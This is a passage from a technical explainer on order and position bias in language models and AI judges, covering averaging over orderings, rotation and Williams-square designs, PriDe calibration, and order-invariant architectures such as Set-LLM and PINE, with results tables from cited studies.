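Averaging also reduces overconfidence. At full precision, the smaller model that Khan and colleagues tested averaged 68% confidence in its answers but got 49% right. Taking the arithmetic mean over four orders lowered its confidence to 58% and raised its accuracy to 55%. For the larger model, confidence fell from 91% to 80% and accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

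### How accuracy can fall

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher probability, so a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Suppose P is the better answer in another comparison, and the judge gives it a probability of 95% when it comes first but 2% when it comes second. A developer who picks an order at random gets the right answer half the time. The mean is 48.5%, so a developer who averages always wrongly picks Q. Using the geometric mean, 38%, leads to the same choice. Yet taking the arithmetic mean reduces the squared error from 0.481 to 0.265, as the identity implies.

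In the original example, averaging raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, because the mean of 62.5% favors P. With two answers and two orders, averaging makes every flipped pair either right in both orders or wrong in both, barring exact ties. Accuracy improves overall only if more of these pairs become right than wrong, and nobody can tell that from the model's answers alone. Wood and colleagues prove that for accuracy, unlike squared error, the gain from combining predictions always depends on what the right answers are, whatever rule combines them.

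Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested averaging over option order with 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice tests. They multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picked the option with the largest product. On tests with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points on average, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every tested order rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these newly consistent errors, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other. So averaging usually picks the answer the model already favored, which helps only if that answer is correct.

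Averaging over both orders can also remove every flip but barely change accuracy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested it on the yes-or-no task of detecting text with planted instructions meant to hijack a model. For the eight models whose probabilities they considered usable, the mean flip rate fell from 18% to zero, which averaging over both orders guarantees. Mean accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%. It improved for three models, got worse for four and stayed the same for one.

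### What the variance theorems assume

The squared-error identity compares the mean with a form picked at random. A developer usually wants to compare it with running the model once on each input as it arrives. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, make this comparison on the assumption that every form of an input is equally likely to arrive. The group average is then the model's expected output for someone who knows the orbit but not the form, and the variance of the output splits into two parts:

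$$\text{Var}\, f(X) = \text{Var}\, \bar{f}(X) + \mathbb{E}_X \text{Var}_g\, f(g \cdot X)$$

The variance of a model's output has two parts, the variation between different inputs and the variation between forms of the same input. Averaging over every form removes the second part and leaves the mean output unchanged. Chen, Dobriban and Lee conclude that averaging an estimate this way keeps its bias the same and never increases its mean squared error. Averaging also never increases the expected value of any other *convex* loss, which is a loss where the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. Squared error and logarithmic loss are convex, but the share of wrong answers is not, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that averaging will preserve accuracy.

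Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for predictions. Under the same assumption and with a convex loss, the averaged model's expected loss is no higher than the original model's, and estimates of that loss from a limited sample vary less. They therefore recommend averaging whenever a trained model is used, even if its training included varied forms.

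They are more cautious about averaging during training. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and averaged its output over four rotations of each picture. Its loss on the training pictures fell, but it overfitted, learning details of those pictures that didn't carry over to new ones. Another network, which averaged over a random sample of 360 rotations, came to depend on the averaging. Its loss on single rotations grew during training, and only its averaged output did well.

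The assumption that all forms are equally likely can easily fail. Suppose people tend to list the better answer first. When P is better, it then usually comes first, and the judge in the example gives it 95%, for a squared error of 0.0025. Averaging would raise the error to 0.141 because it discards the information in the order. Chen and colleagues also study the case in which the forms are only roughly equally likely. Averaging still removes the variation between forms, but it can now shift the mean output, so it helps only if the benefit of removing the variation outweighs the harm from the shift.

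Both papers also require a way to draw a change of form uniformly at random. This is easy for reorderings, because there are finitely many. It is impossible for units if any positive number can be a conversion factor, because no uniform distribution covers all positive numbers. A developer could average over a short list of common units, but converting to one unit takes less computation.

### Cost, free text and shared biases

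An exact average requires running the model on every form, and a list of $K$ options has $K!$ orders, or 720 for six options. Yuan and Yuan needed the exact average as a reference and computed it only for lists of four and six. For 192 questions with six options, that took 138,240 runs of each model they tested this way. Long lists therefore require averaging over a subset of the orders, which usually gives somewhat worse results. *Hearing the Order* (2025), for example, reports that models answering questions about sound recordings did better with a vote over all orders than over rotations of the list.

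Free text can't be averaged. If a judge writes a paragraph on why P is clearer and, when the order is swapped, a paragraph on why Q is clearer, no paragraph lies halfway between them. The developer can average only the part of the reply that takes a fixed set of values, such as a verdict or a score, and the combined verdict then has no explanation. The reply to a request such as "Advise me on this contract" may contain nothing that can be averaged.

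Averaging also can't remove a bias that every form shares. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge whose log-odds for P, when P comes first, are

$$q_P - q_Q + \gamma + a_P - a_Q$$

where $q$ is the ability of the model that wrote each answer, $\gamma$ is the effect of coming first, and $a$ is the judge's affinity for that model, which may be the judge itself. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $\gamma$ and changes nothing else, so the mean of the two log-odds is $q_P - q_Q + a_P - a_Q$. The judge in the example has a mean of 1.05. All of that could reflect the quality of P, or all of it could be favoritism, and running more orders wouldn't help to tell which.

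The same problem arises with length. A judge that prefers padded answers will favor them in both orders, so averaging over the orders won't remove the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an answer from the judge's preference for how it is presented, so any correction needs an extra assumption or outside evidence, such as human ratings. Among the fifteen judges in that study, the preference for wordy answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, for example by checking whether it prefers a padded version of an answer to the original.

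## Averaging over a few orderings: rotation, reversal and balanced designs

Averaging over every order of a long list takes too many runs, so developers usually average over a small set of orders. The orders they choose determine which order effects cancel and which remain.

### Swaps, random orders and rotations

Two items have only two possible orders, so a developer can test both instead of choosing a subset. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders. If the preference changes with the order, the developer should declare a tie or send the pair to a human reviewer.

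For longer lists, the simplest method is to shuffle the items several times. The result still differs somewhat from the average over every order, and the expected square of this difference is the *excess error*. It is also the amount by which the squared error exceeds that of the full average. Yuan and Yuan show that averaging over $m$ different random orders of $K$ items leaves an excess error equal to

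$$\frac{K! - m}{m\,(K! - 1)}$$

of the variance over the orbit. This is slightly less than $1/m$. Three random orders therefore leave about a third of the variance and six leave about a sixth, so each extra run helps less than the one before.

Shuffling also works when the model returns a whole ranking, which can't be averaged like a probability. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffle the list, ask the model to rank it, and repeat this 20 times. Their method, permutation self-consistency, then returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the 20 results, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. If three runs return ABC, ACB and BAC, the method returns ABC, because it differs from the other two by one pair each, for a total of 2, while ACB and BAC each have a total of 3.

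On a task of sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, this raised the rank correlation with the correct order from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4 and from 0.35 to 0.53 for the small model Mistral 7B. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 gave. The gains were smaller when the models ranked documents by relevance, averaging 5% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old.

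Rotation is more systematic. The developer moves the first item to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until every item has occupied every position once. For four items, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Rotating $K$ items takes $K$ runs instead of $K!$. Averaging the results cancels any preference that depends only on position, at least if it adds a fixed amount to the quantity being averaged.

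On multiple-choice questions, a model's apparent preference for the first option may be a preference for the letter A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by removing the letters. Most of the imbalance between options then disappeared for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but some other models still strongly preferred certain positions. Rotation deals with both preferences, because the letters stay in place while the options move.

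### Measuring the position preference once

If a model has the same position preference on every question, a developer can measure it on a few questions and correct the rest. This is the idea behind PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose. It assumes that the probability the model gives to a letter is proportional to a product:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

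The first factor is the model's preference for the letter and its position, and the second is its belief about the option that currently has that letter.

The developer runs a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation. For each sampled question, the developer takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the rotations, then rescales the means to get the prior. This works because each letter is paired with each option exactly once, so the content factors have the same product for every letter and cancel when rescaled. The developer then averages the priors over the sample. For each remaining question, the developer runs the model once, divides each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescales the results.

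The judge from the previous section gave whichever answer came first 95% in one order and 70% in the other. The geometric means are 0.82 for the first position and 0.12 for the second, which rescale to a prior of 87% and 13%. Suppose the whole sample gives the same prior, and the judge then gives the first answer in a new pair 80%. Dividing by the prior gives 0.80/0.87 = 0.92 for the first answer and 0.20/0.13 = 1.53 for the second, or 38% and 62% after rescaling. The correction changes the verdict to the second answer because the judge gave the first answer less than the 87% it usually gives that position.

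Contextual calibration estimates the bias from a blank input, which may suit one of the answers. PriDe avoids this by using real questions, but it still applies one correction to every question. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated in one subject area also reduced the bias in others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different.

In its original tests on 20 models that are now obsolete, PriDe gave better results than rotation for the same small number of runs. In Yuan and Yuan's tests on newer models, it was more accurate than a single uncorrected run for five of seven models but less accurate than every method that averaged six runs. For Gemma-4-31B, accuracy was 69.8% with one uncorrected run, 70.8% with PriDe and 75.6% with rotation. PriDe is therefore mainly useful when a developer can run each question only once.

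### Precedence cycles

Rotating a list doesn't change its cyclic order, meaning which item follows which when the first item is counted as following the last. ABC, BCA and CAB share one cyclic order, and CBA, BAC and ACB share the reverse. Averaging over the three rotations of a list therefore doesn't reduce any effect of its cyclic order.

Such an effect could arise if reading A first makes B look worse, reading B first makes C look worse, and reading C first makes A look worse. Yuan and Yuan call this a *precedence cycle*. In the table, each pair scores +1 if it appears in the order named at the top of the column and −1 otherwise.

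| Order | A before B | B before C | C before A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| BCA | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| CAB | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| CBA | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| BAC | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| ACB | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 45% in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and 35% in CBA, BAC and ACB. The average over all six is 40%. Rotation alone gives 45% if the developer starts from ABC and 35% if the developer starts from CBA, so the result still depends on the list's original order. Reversing any order in one group gives an order in the other, so averaging over the rotations and their reversals cancels the effect and gives 40%.

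Yuan and Yuan prove that any combination of effects from one item preceding another has two parts. One part comes from a separate score for each item and depends only on the items' positions, so rotation removes it. The other part consists of cycles, which rotation leaves unchanged. With $K$ items, there are $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ independent cycles, which is one for three items, 10 for six and 36 for ten.

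### Testing with the same orders

Testers often use rotations to measure order effects as well as to remove them. In the example, a tester who runs ABC, BCA and CAB gets 45% each time and concludes that order doesn't matter, even though 45% is five points too high.

This follows from the error decomposition in the previous section, applied to a chosen set of orders. If the starting order is random, then on average

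$$\text{variance within the set} + \text{excess error of its mean} = \text{variance over all orders}$$

Testing a model on a set of orders therefore misses exactly the variation that remains after averaging over the same set. A developer who averages over rotations and then tests with rotations can't detect that remaining variation. In Yuan and Yuan's seven models, tests with rotations captured 86% to 95% of the variation due to order. The equality between missed and remaining variation holds for the variance of the probabilities, but it doesn't determine the flip rate.

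### The Williams square

Running every rotation and its reversal removes precedence cycles but doubles the number of runs. The *Williams square*, a 1949 design for experiments in which one treatment may affect the next, removes them in $K$ runs when the number of items, $K$, is even. For four items numbered 0 to 3, its orders are 0132, 1203, 2310 and 3021. The third and fourth are the first and second read backwards.

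The table compares it with rotation and with a compromise that uses half of the rotations and their reversals.

| | Rotation | Half rotation, half reversals | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0123, 1230, 2301, 3012 | 0123, 2301, 3210, 1032 | 0132, 1203, 2310, 3021 |
| Runs with a given item in a given position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with 0 before 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Runs with 0 next to 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
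| Runs with 0 next to 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three designs balance positions. The two with reversals also balance precedence, because if 0 comes before 1 in one order, it comes after 1 in the reversed order. Only the Williams square balances adjacency, by putting every pair of items next to each other in exactly two runs. Balancing adjacency matters if the model judges an item partly by comparing it with its neighbors.

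To build the square for any even $K$, the developer starts with the zigzag $0, 1, K-1, 2, K-2, \ldots$, which is 015243 for six items. The developer gets each later order by adding 1 to every number in the previous one, with $K-1$ going back to 0. The developer should also assign the numbers to the items at random.

When the number of items $K$ is odd, the design needs $2K$ runs, because balancing positions requires a multiple of $K$ orders and pairing each order with its reversal requires an even number. For five items, the five rotations and their reversals provide the ten runs needed.

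### How much the choice of orders matters

Yuan and Yuan's November 2026 study tested these designs on seven open models, using 500 six-option questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Every design used six runs per question. The middle columns of the table show the excess error as a percentage of the variance over all orders. "Reversal pairs" are three random orders and their reversals. The last two columns show the percentage of cases in which two averages with different random starting orders led to different answers.

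| Model | Random orders | Reversal pairs | Rotation | Williams | Flips, rotation | Flips, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 16.7 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
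| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.1 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 28.1 | 20.2 |

The Williams square had a lower excess error and fewer flips than rotation on all seven models. On the two strongest, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, it cut the excess error by 61.2% and 40.0%, though these are reductions in squared error of only 0.005 and 0.008. Even with the Williams square's six balanced runs, between 9% and 20% of answers depended on the starting order.

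Rotation does worse as lists get longer. With ten options, it left more excess error than ten random orders on six of the seven models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the excess error was 15.5% with rotation, 9.7% with random orders and 4.2% with the Williams square. Running more random orders reduces the variance, but rotation never reduces the variance from the cycles, and longer lists have more cycles.

The Williams square can also be improved. In its six-item version, items two places apart always have consecutive numbers (counting 5 and 0 as consecutive), so the same pairs recur at that distance. Another square, starting from 021453, is balanced in all the same ways but spreads these pairs out more. It left slightly less excess error than the Williams square on five of the seven models. With eight and ten options, similar squares did so on all seven.

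The choice of orders mattered much less for accuracy, where most of the improvement came from averaging over several orders. On 2,000 questions, Qwen3.8-27B got 64.0% right with one run, 68.3% with six random orders, 68.9% with rotation and 69.6% with the Williams square. Gemma-4-31B got 69.8%, 74.1%, 75.6% and 76.5% under the same conditions.

Before the main runs, Yuan and Yuan fixed eight pass-or-fail tests, and five of them failed. One concerned accuracy. Over all seven models, the Williams square beat rotation by 0.69 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.36, which wasn't strong enough to meet their standard. The other failures were:

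- a test of whether precedence cycles explain why rotation did worse than reversal pairs on Qwen3.8-27B
- a test of whether measurements of judges with one prompt carry over to another
- two tests of a method for predicting the designs' performance from a small trial

The test of the reduction in excess error on the two strongest models passed clearly. The other two passes are weaker evidence. In one, all 13 predictions about which design would do better were correct, but the method made no prediction for the other 71 comparisons. The other tested predictions of the list length at which rotation starts to do worse than reversal pairs. Five of the seven predictions were close enough to count as correct, but guessing eight options every time would have got six.

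Because the test of cycles failed, the explanation is less certain than the result. Yuan and Yuan ran all 720 orders on three models, which let them measure the cycles directly. In each model, the cycles were large enough to account for the whole difference between rotation and the Williams square. This fits the theory, but it only describes three models and does not confirm the cause.

Yuan and Yuan also used five of the models as judges that pick the best of four answers. The Williams square again had the lowest excess error on all five. Among only the comparisons where order could change the verdict, Llama-3.1-8B's flips fell from 23.5% with rotation to 19.7% with the Williams square, but its accuracy rose by just 0.06 points.

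### Balanced orders against random ones

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from balancing. It studied judges that read one text and choose a score from a rubric, which describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. The order of the descriptions affects the choice. When every score appeared equally often in every position, an unbiased judge would have picked each position 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 17% of the time and the first 28%.

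They compared three ways to use ten runs per text: a balanced set of the five rotations and their reversals, ten random orders, and the usual order from 1 to 5 repeated ten times. They then measured how well the average scores correlated with human ratings, for six judges on two datasets. Balanced orders were hardly better than random ones. The difference in correlation ranged from −0.008 to +0.015, and in 10 of the 12 cases it was consistent with zero. Balanced orders beat the repeated order in 8 of the 12 cases. The largest gains, 0.07 to 0.08, were for judges with a strong position bias.

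Some of this gain may come from finer-grained scores rather than from removing bias. The judges ran at zero temperature, so repeating one prompt ten times gave nearly the same whole number each time. Averaging over ten different orders can give a score such as 3.4, which distinguishes between texts more finely. Xu and colleagues found a similar improvement for Qwen3.5-9B when they left its bias in place and averaged its scores at a higher temperature. The correlation between its scores and human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31.

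These results are compatible with Yuan and Yuan's. By their formula, averaging over ten random orders of five descriptions leaves only about 9% of the variance due to order, so balancing can't remove much more. Yuan and Yuan measured the distance from the model's own average over all orders, whereas human ratings differ from a judge's scores for many reasons besides order. Balanced designs should therefore matter most when a developer has few runs and wants the result itself to be reproducible. Otherwise, a few random orders are usually enough. In the rubric study, three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%.

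Order can affect decisions even when the correlation with human ratings barely changes. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt by their scores. Switching from one repeated order to balanced orders changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts, although some of these changes may only have broken ties between whole-number scores.

Balancing the order of one list also doesn't correct for order effects in another list in the same prompt. When a judge scored several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria affected the scores. For Qwen3.5-9B, moving one criterion changed that criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

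### Judging many items in one prompt

The Williams square was designed to balance the effect of one treatment on the next, and a similar effect occurs when AI judges assess many items in a row. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and asked them to accept or reject each one in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance.

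Li and Ding describe this with a statistical model in which the log-odds of accepting a proposal are

$$\theta + \beta Y + \gamma F + u$$

where $\theta$ is the proposal's quality in the judge's view, $Y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 for the first proposal in the list and 0 for the rest, and $u$ is how lenient the judge is on that run. For all three judges, $\beta$ was negative. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to verdicts further back in the list.

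Random orders and simple averages work for finding the best item. Li and Ding prove that this method picks the right item if there are enough runs and the best item is far enough ahead. In simulations with six items and 6 to 18 runs, the Williams square raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modeled on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no measurable difference for a judge modeled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose acceptance rate hardly depended on position.

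Comparing two groups of items, such as the outputs of two methods, is harder, and no choice of orders solves the problem. Suppose every item in group B has log-odds of −1 (a 27% chance of acceptance), while half the items in group A have log-odds of 1 (73%) and half have −3 (5%). Both groups have average log-odds of −1, but the average acceptance rate is 39% for A and 27% for B, entirely because A's items vary more in quality.

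More runs increase confidence in the conclusion without making it more correct. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality but different spreads. A test based on simple averages wrongly found a difference in quality 18% of the time with 30 runs and 55% of the time with 150. Fitting the statistical model and testing the difference in average $\theta$ kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

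Whether the simple average is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average on the log-odds scale, but the judge would still accept more items from group A. A developer who wants to predict how many items will pass should compare acceptance rates, and one who wants to know which method produces better items on average should fit the model.

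## Models built to ignore order

Averaging removes the effect of order by running a model several times. A developer can instead change the model so that a single run gives the same answer whatever order the input is in. This is possible because information about order enters a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, in only two places.

### How order enters a transformer

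In each layer of a transformer, a step called *attention* gives token $i$ a weighted sum of information from other tokens:

$$x_i' = \sum_j A_{ij} W x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}\, e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k M_{ik}\, e^{z_{ik}}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that represents token $j$, and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. The score $z_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ can attend to token $j$ and 0 otherwise. A sum is the same in any order, so attention by itself ignores order. The other steps in a layer process each token separately.

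Order affects a model through its *position encoding* and its *causal mask*. The position encoding makes the attention scores depend on where the tokens are in the text. The causal mask sets $M_{ij}$ to 0 for every token $j$ after token $i$, so each token can use only itself and earlier ones. If a model reads P and then Q, the tokens of Q can use those of P, but not the reverse. Removing the position encoding isn't enough to make a model ignore order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites an earlier proof that the mask alone lets a network reconstruct the order.

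### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer convert an existing model into one that ignores the order of a marked set of items. The conversion has four steps:

1. Give every token the same position.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt use one another. The model still writes its reply from left to right.
3. Number the tokens again, but start every item in the set from the same position.
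4. Hide the items from one another, so that a token can use its own item and the text outside the set, but no other item.

After the first two steps, the model can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The third step restores word order within each item, but some inputs remain ambiguous. Suppose the set contains "Acme is cheap" and "Zenith is slow", and each description starts at position 6. "Cheap" and "slow" are then both at position 8, and would be even if the two words were swapped, so the model couldn't tell the two versions apart. The fourth step lets the model use "Acme" but not "Zenith" when it processes "cheap", so it can tell which supplier the word describes.

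The attention formula implies that order no longer matters. When two items are swapped, each token keeps its position number, so every score $z_{ij}$ stays the same. Tokens from the same item still belong together, so the mask allows the same pairs. Each token's sum therefore has the same terms and gives the same result. This holds in every layer, because each layer starts from the results of the one before. The model produces its answer from the tokens after the set, and the results for these tokens are therefore the same in every order.

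The model needs training to work with these changes. Egressy and Stühmer first trained each model on about 10,000 general instructions and then on the questions for each test. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, most with four options. The ordinary models had the same training but not the four changes.

| Model | Ordinary, average over orders | Ordinary, worst-form accuracy | Majority vote over all orders | Set-LLM |
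|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Across four tests, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average in 18 of 20 model-test combinations and beat the majority vote in 16. Three of its four losses to the vote were on ARC, with the three largest models. Many of these gaps are small, and each result comes from one random seed. But Set-LLM needs only one run, compared with 24 for the vote. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 with the ordinary model and 8,621 with the vote.

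A model built to ignore order can give different answers from a majority vote of the original model across orderings. For Gemma 2B, Set-LLM and the majority vote agreed on only 68% of ARC questions.

The guarantee also requires more precise arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and these differences build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer trained at 16-bit precision but had to evaluate at 32-bit precision, which is slower. They did this for all models, so the times above don't show the slowdown.

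### The same change without training

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, had already made a similar change to existing models without training them. Their method, *set-based prompting*, also gives the items shared positions and hides them from one another, but keeps the causal mask for the rest of the text. It takes slightly less computation than an ordinary run because the model compares fewer pairs of tokens.

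The effect on accuracy depended on the model. On MMLU, McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the method's accuracy with ordinary prompting under all 24 orders of the answer options. The method did at least as well as a fairly typical order for the Llama 2 models, but about as badly as the worst order for Llama 3.

Three things may explain why set-based prompting lowers accuracy. The model does less computation. It also has less information as it reads each option, because it can't read the second option in light of the first as it normally would. Finally, tokens after the list can attend to several tokens that share one position, which never happens in ordinary training. Some evidence supports this last reason. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 usually does better than the base version, but with set-based prompting the two scored almost the same on MMLU. The unfamiliar input seems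 to have cancelled the benefit of the extra training.

When a model had to find one fact among ten documents, splitting them into a few groups and hiding the groups from one another seemed to work better than hiding every document from the rest. The order within each group can then affect the answer, so the developer gives up part of the guarantee that order doesn't matter.

If unfamiliar input is the problem, training on such input should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tested this on two versions of Llama 2 7B, using MMLU questions in the set format. They compared two training objectives. The usual one, cross-entropy, raises the probability of the right answer. The other also penalizes close competitors:

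$$L = \max\left(0,\; 1 - (p - n_{\max})\right)$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the right answer and $n_{\max}$ is that of the most probable wrong one. The loss is zero once the right answer leads by at least 1.

With this second objective, accuracy in the set format rose on all three tests, including two whose questions weren't in the training data. It exceeded the share of questions that the original model answered correctly in at least one of two ordinary orders. Part of this gain may come from training on exam questions, which the original model hadn't had. But training on ordinary lists improved accuracy in the set format less, so training on the format itself matters too.

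In Brown and McIlroy's experiments, training with cross-entropy lowered accuracy. They conclude that training for a margin over wrong answers is essential, but Egressy and Stühmer succeeded with cross-entropy. The failure may therefore reflect other details of Brown and McIlroy's training, such as its much lower learning rate.

The gains didn't extend to writing. Brown and McIlroy split 20-sentence excerpts from company reports into four groups and had the chat version of Llama 2 summarize them. The summaries were clearly worse in the set format, both before and after training. This is a harsh test because a report's sentences are in a meaningful order, so the reordered versions aren't equivalent.

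### PINE

A judge has to compare items, so hiding them from one another is a particular drawback. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE (position-invariant inference), which lets items attend to one another and needs no training. For each item, the model computes how much attention it would give every other item, ignoring position. It then treats that item as the last and places the others before it, with the most relevant one closest. These arrangements depend only on content, so the input order has no effect. The attention scores also have to be divided by each item's length, because without this step PINE replaced position bias with length bias in early trials.

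Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a judge model picks the better of two responses. The table gives the six largest judges' accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
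| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases, but their random-order baseline looks too low. A random order puts the better response first about half the time, so accuracy should fall roughly midway between the first two columns. The reported baseline is below both columns for four of the six judges. Compared with the midpoint, PINE raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points for five judges and lowered it by almost 7 for Qwen 1.5 72B. On the whole benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 77.4% with PINE, compared with 78.0% and 76.5% in the two fixed arrangements.

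The case for letting items attend to one another is stronger. With Llama 3 8B, PINE scored 73.4% on the reasoning questions, while an earlier method that hides the items from one another and gives them shared positions scored 56.5%.

When Llama 3 70B answered questions from a set of documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary runs with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run with two responses and about eight times as long with 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues hadn't optimized the code. With two responses, running the model once in each order takes about as long as PINE.

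Yuan and Yuan got worse results with their own variant of PINE. On six-option exam questions, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.4% for Gemma-4-31B, from 38.9% to 31.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.2% to 35.8% for Olmo-3-7B. The Williams square had raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy to 76.5%. The variant was also slower than the square's six runs, which a computer can process together. When the same models judged four candidate answers, the variant helped two of the three, raising Gemma-4-31B from 82.2% to 84.2%. Yuan and Yuan caution that their variant is not a validated reference implementation, so these results are weak evidence against PINE itself.

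The variant didn't make the answers invariant on the exam questions. The options' letters stayed in place when the options moved, so the same option could be "A" in one order and "D" in another. This changed the option's text, and the proof no longer applied. Between 32% and 60% of answers changed with the order, far more than with the Williams square. Set-LLM and set-based prompting also lose their guarantee if the options have letters or numbers. A developer has to leave out the labels and identify the chosen option by its text.

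Yuan and Yuan couldn't use the variant on four of their seven models, which contain layers other than standard attention. In many such models, some layers process the text one token at a time, so these layers also make the output depend on order. All of these methods also require access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give their customers.

### Whether an ordinary transformer can undo a reordering

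An ordinary model might learn to ignore order by sorting the list internally before using it. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study an easier version of this task, in which the network receives a shuffled list and a description of how it was shuffled, and has to restore the original order.

A simplified transformer with a causal mask provably can't restore a reordered list to its original order, however many layers it has and whatever its weights are, so more training wouldn't help. Suppose the list arrives as C, A, B and should become A, B, C. The first position must output A, but the mask prevents it from using anything that comes later, including A. Every reordering moves at least one item to a later position, so undoing it always requires moving that item back to an earlier one.

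Removing the causal mask, as Set-LLM does for the prompt, makes the task possible with only two layers. So does adding blank tokens after the input, because tokens in that position can use the whole list and hold the restored version. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why models do better when they write out their reasoning, since the extra text provides similar space.

The theorem leaves open whether a causal transformer can be invariant. Restoring the original order is one way to achieve invariance, but many tasks don't require that step. To find the lowest of three bids, a model only needs to compare the prices, and the tokens after the list can attend to all three. The proof is also limited to attention-only networks and a particular input format. Even if a model could sort its input, this would only put the input in a standard order, and any position bias would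 remain.

### Why framing, language and persona are different

The proofs for Set-LLM, set-based prompting and PINE all require every version of the input to contain exactly the same tokens, grouped into the same items. The versions then differ only in the order of the items, and a developer can remove that difference by changing the positions assigned to tokens and the attention mask.

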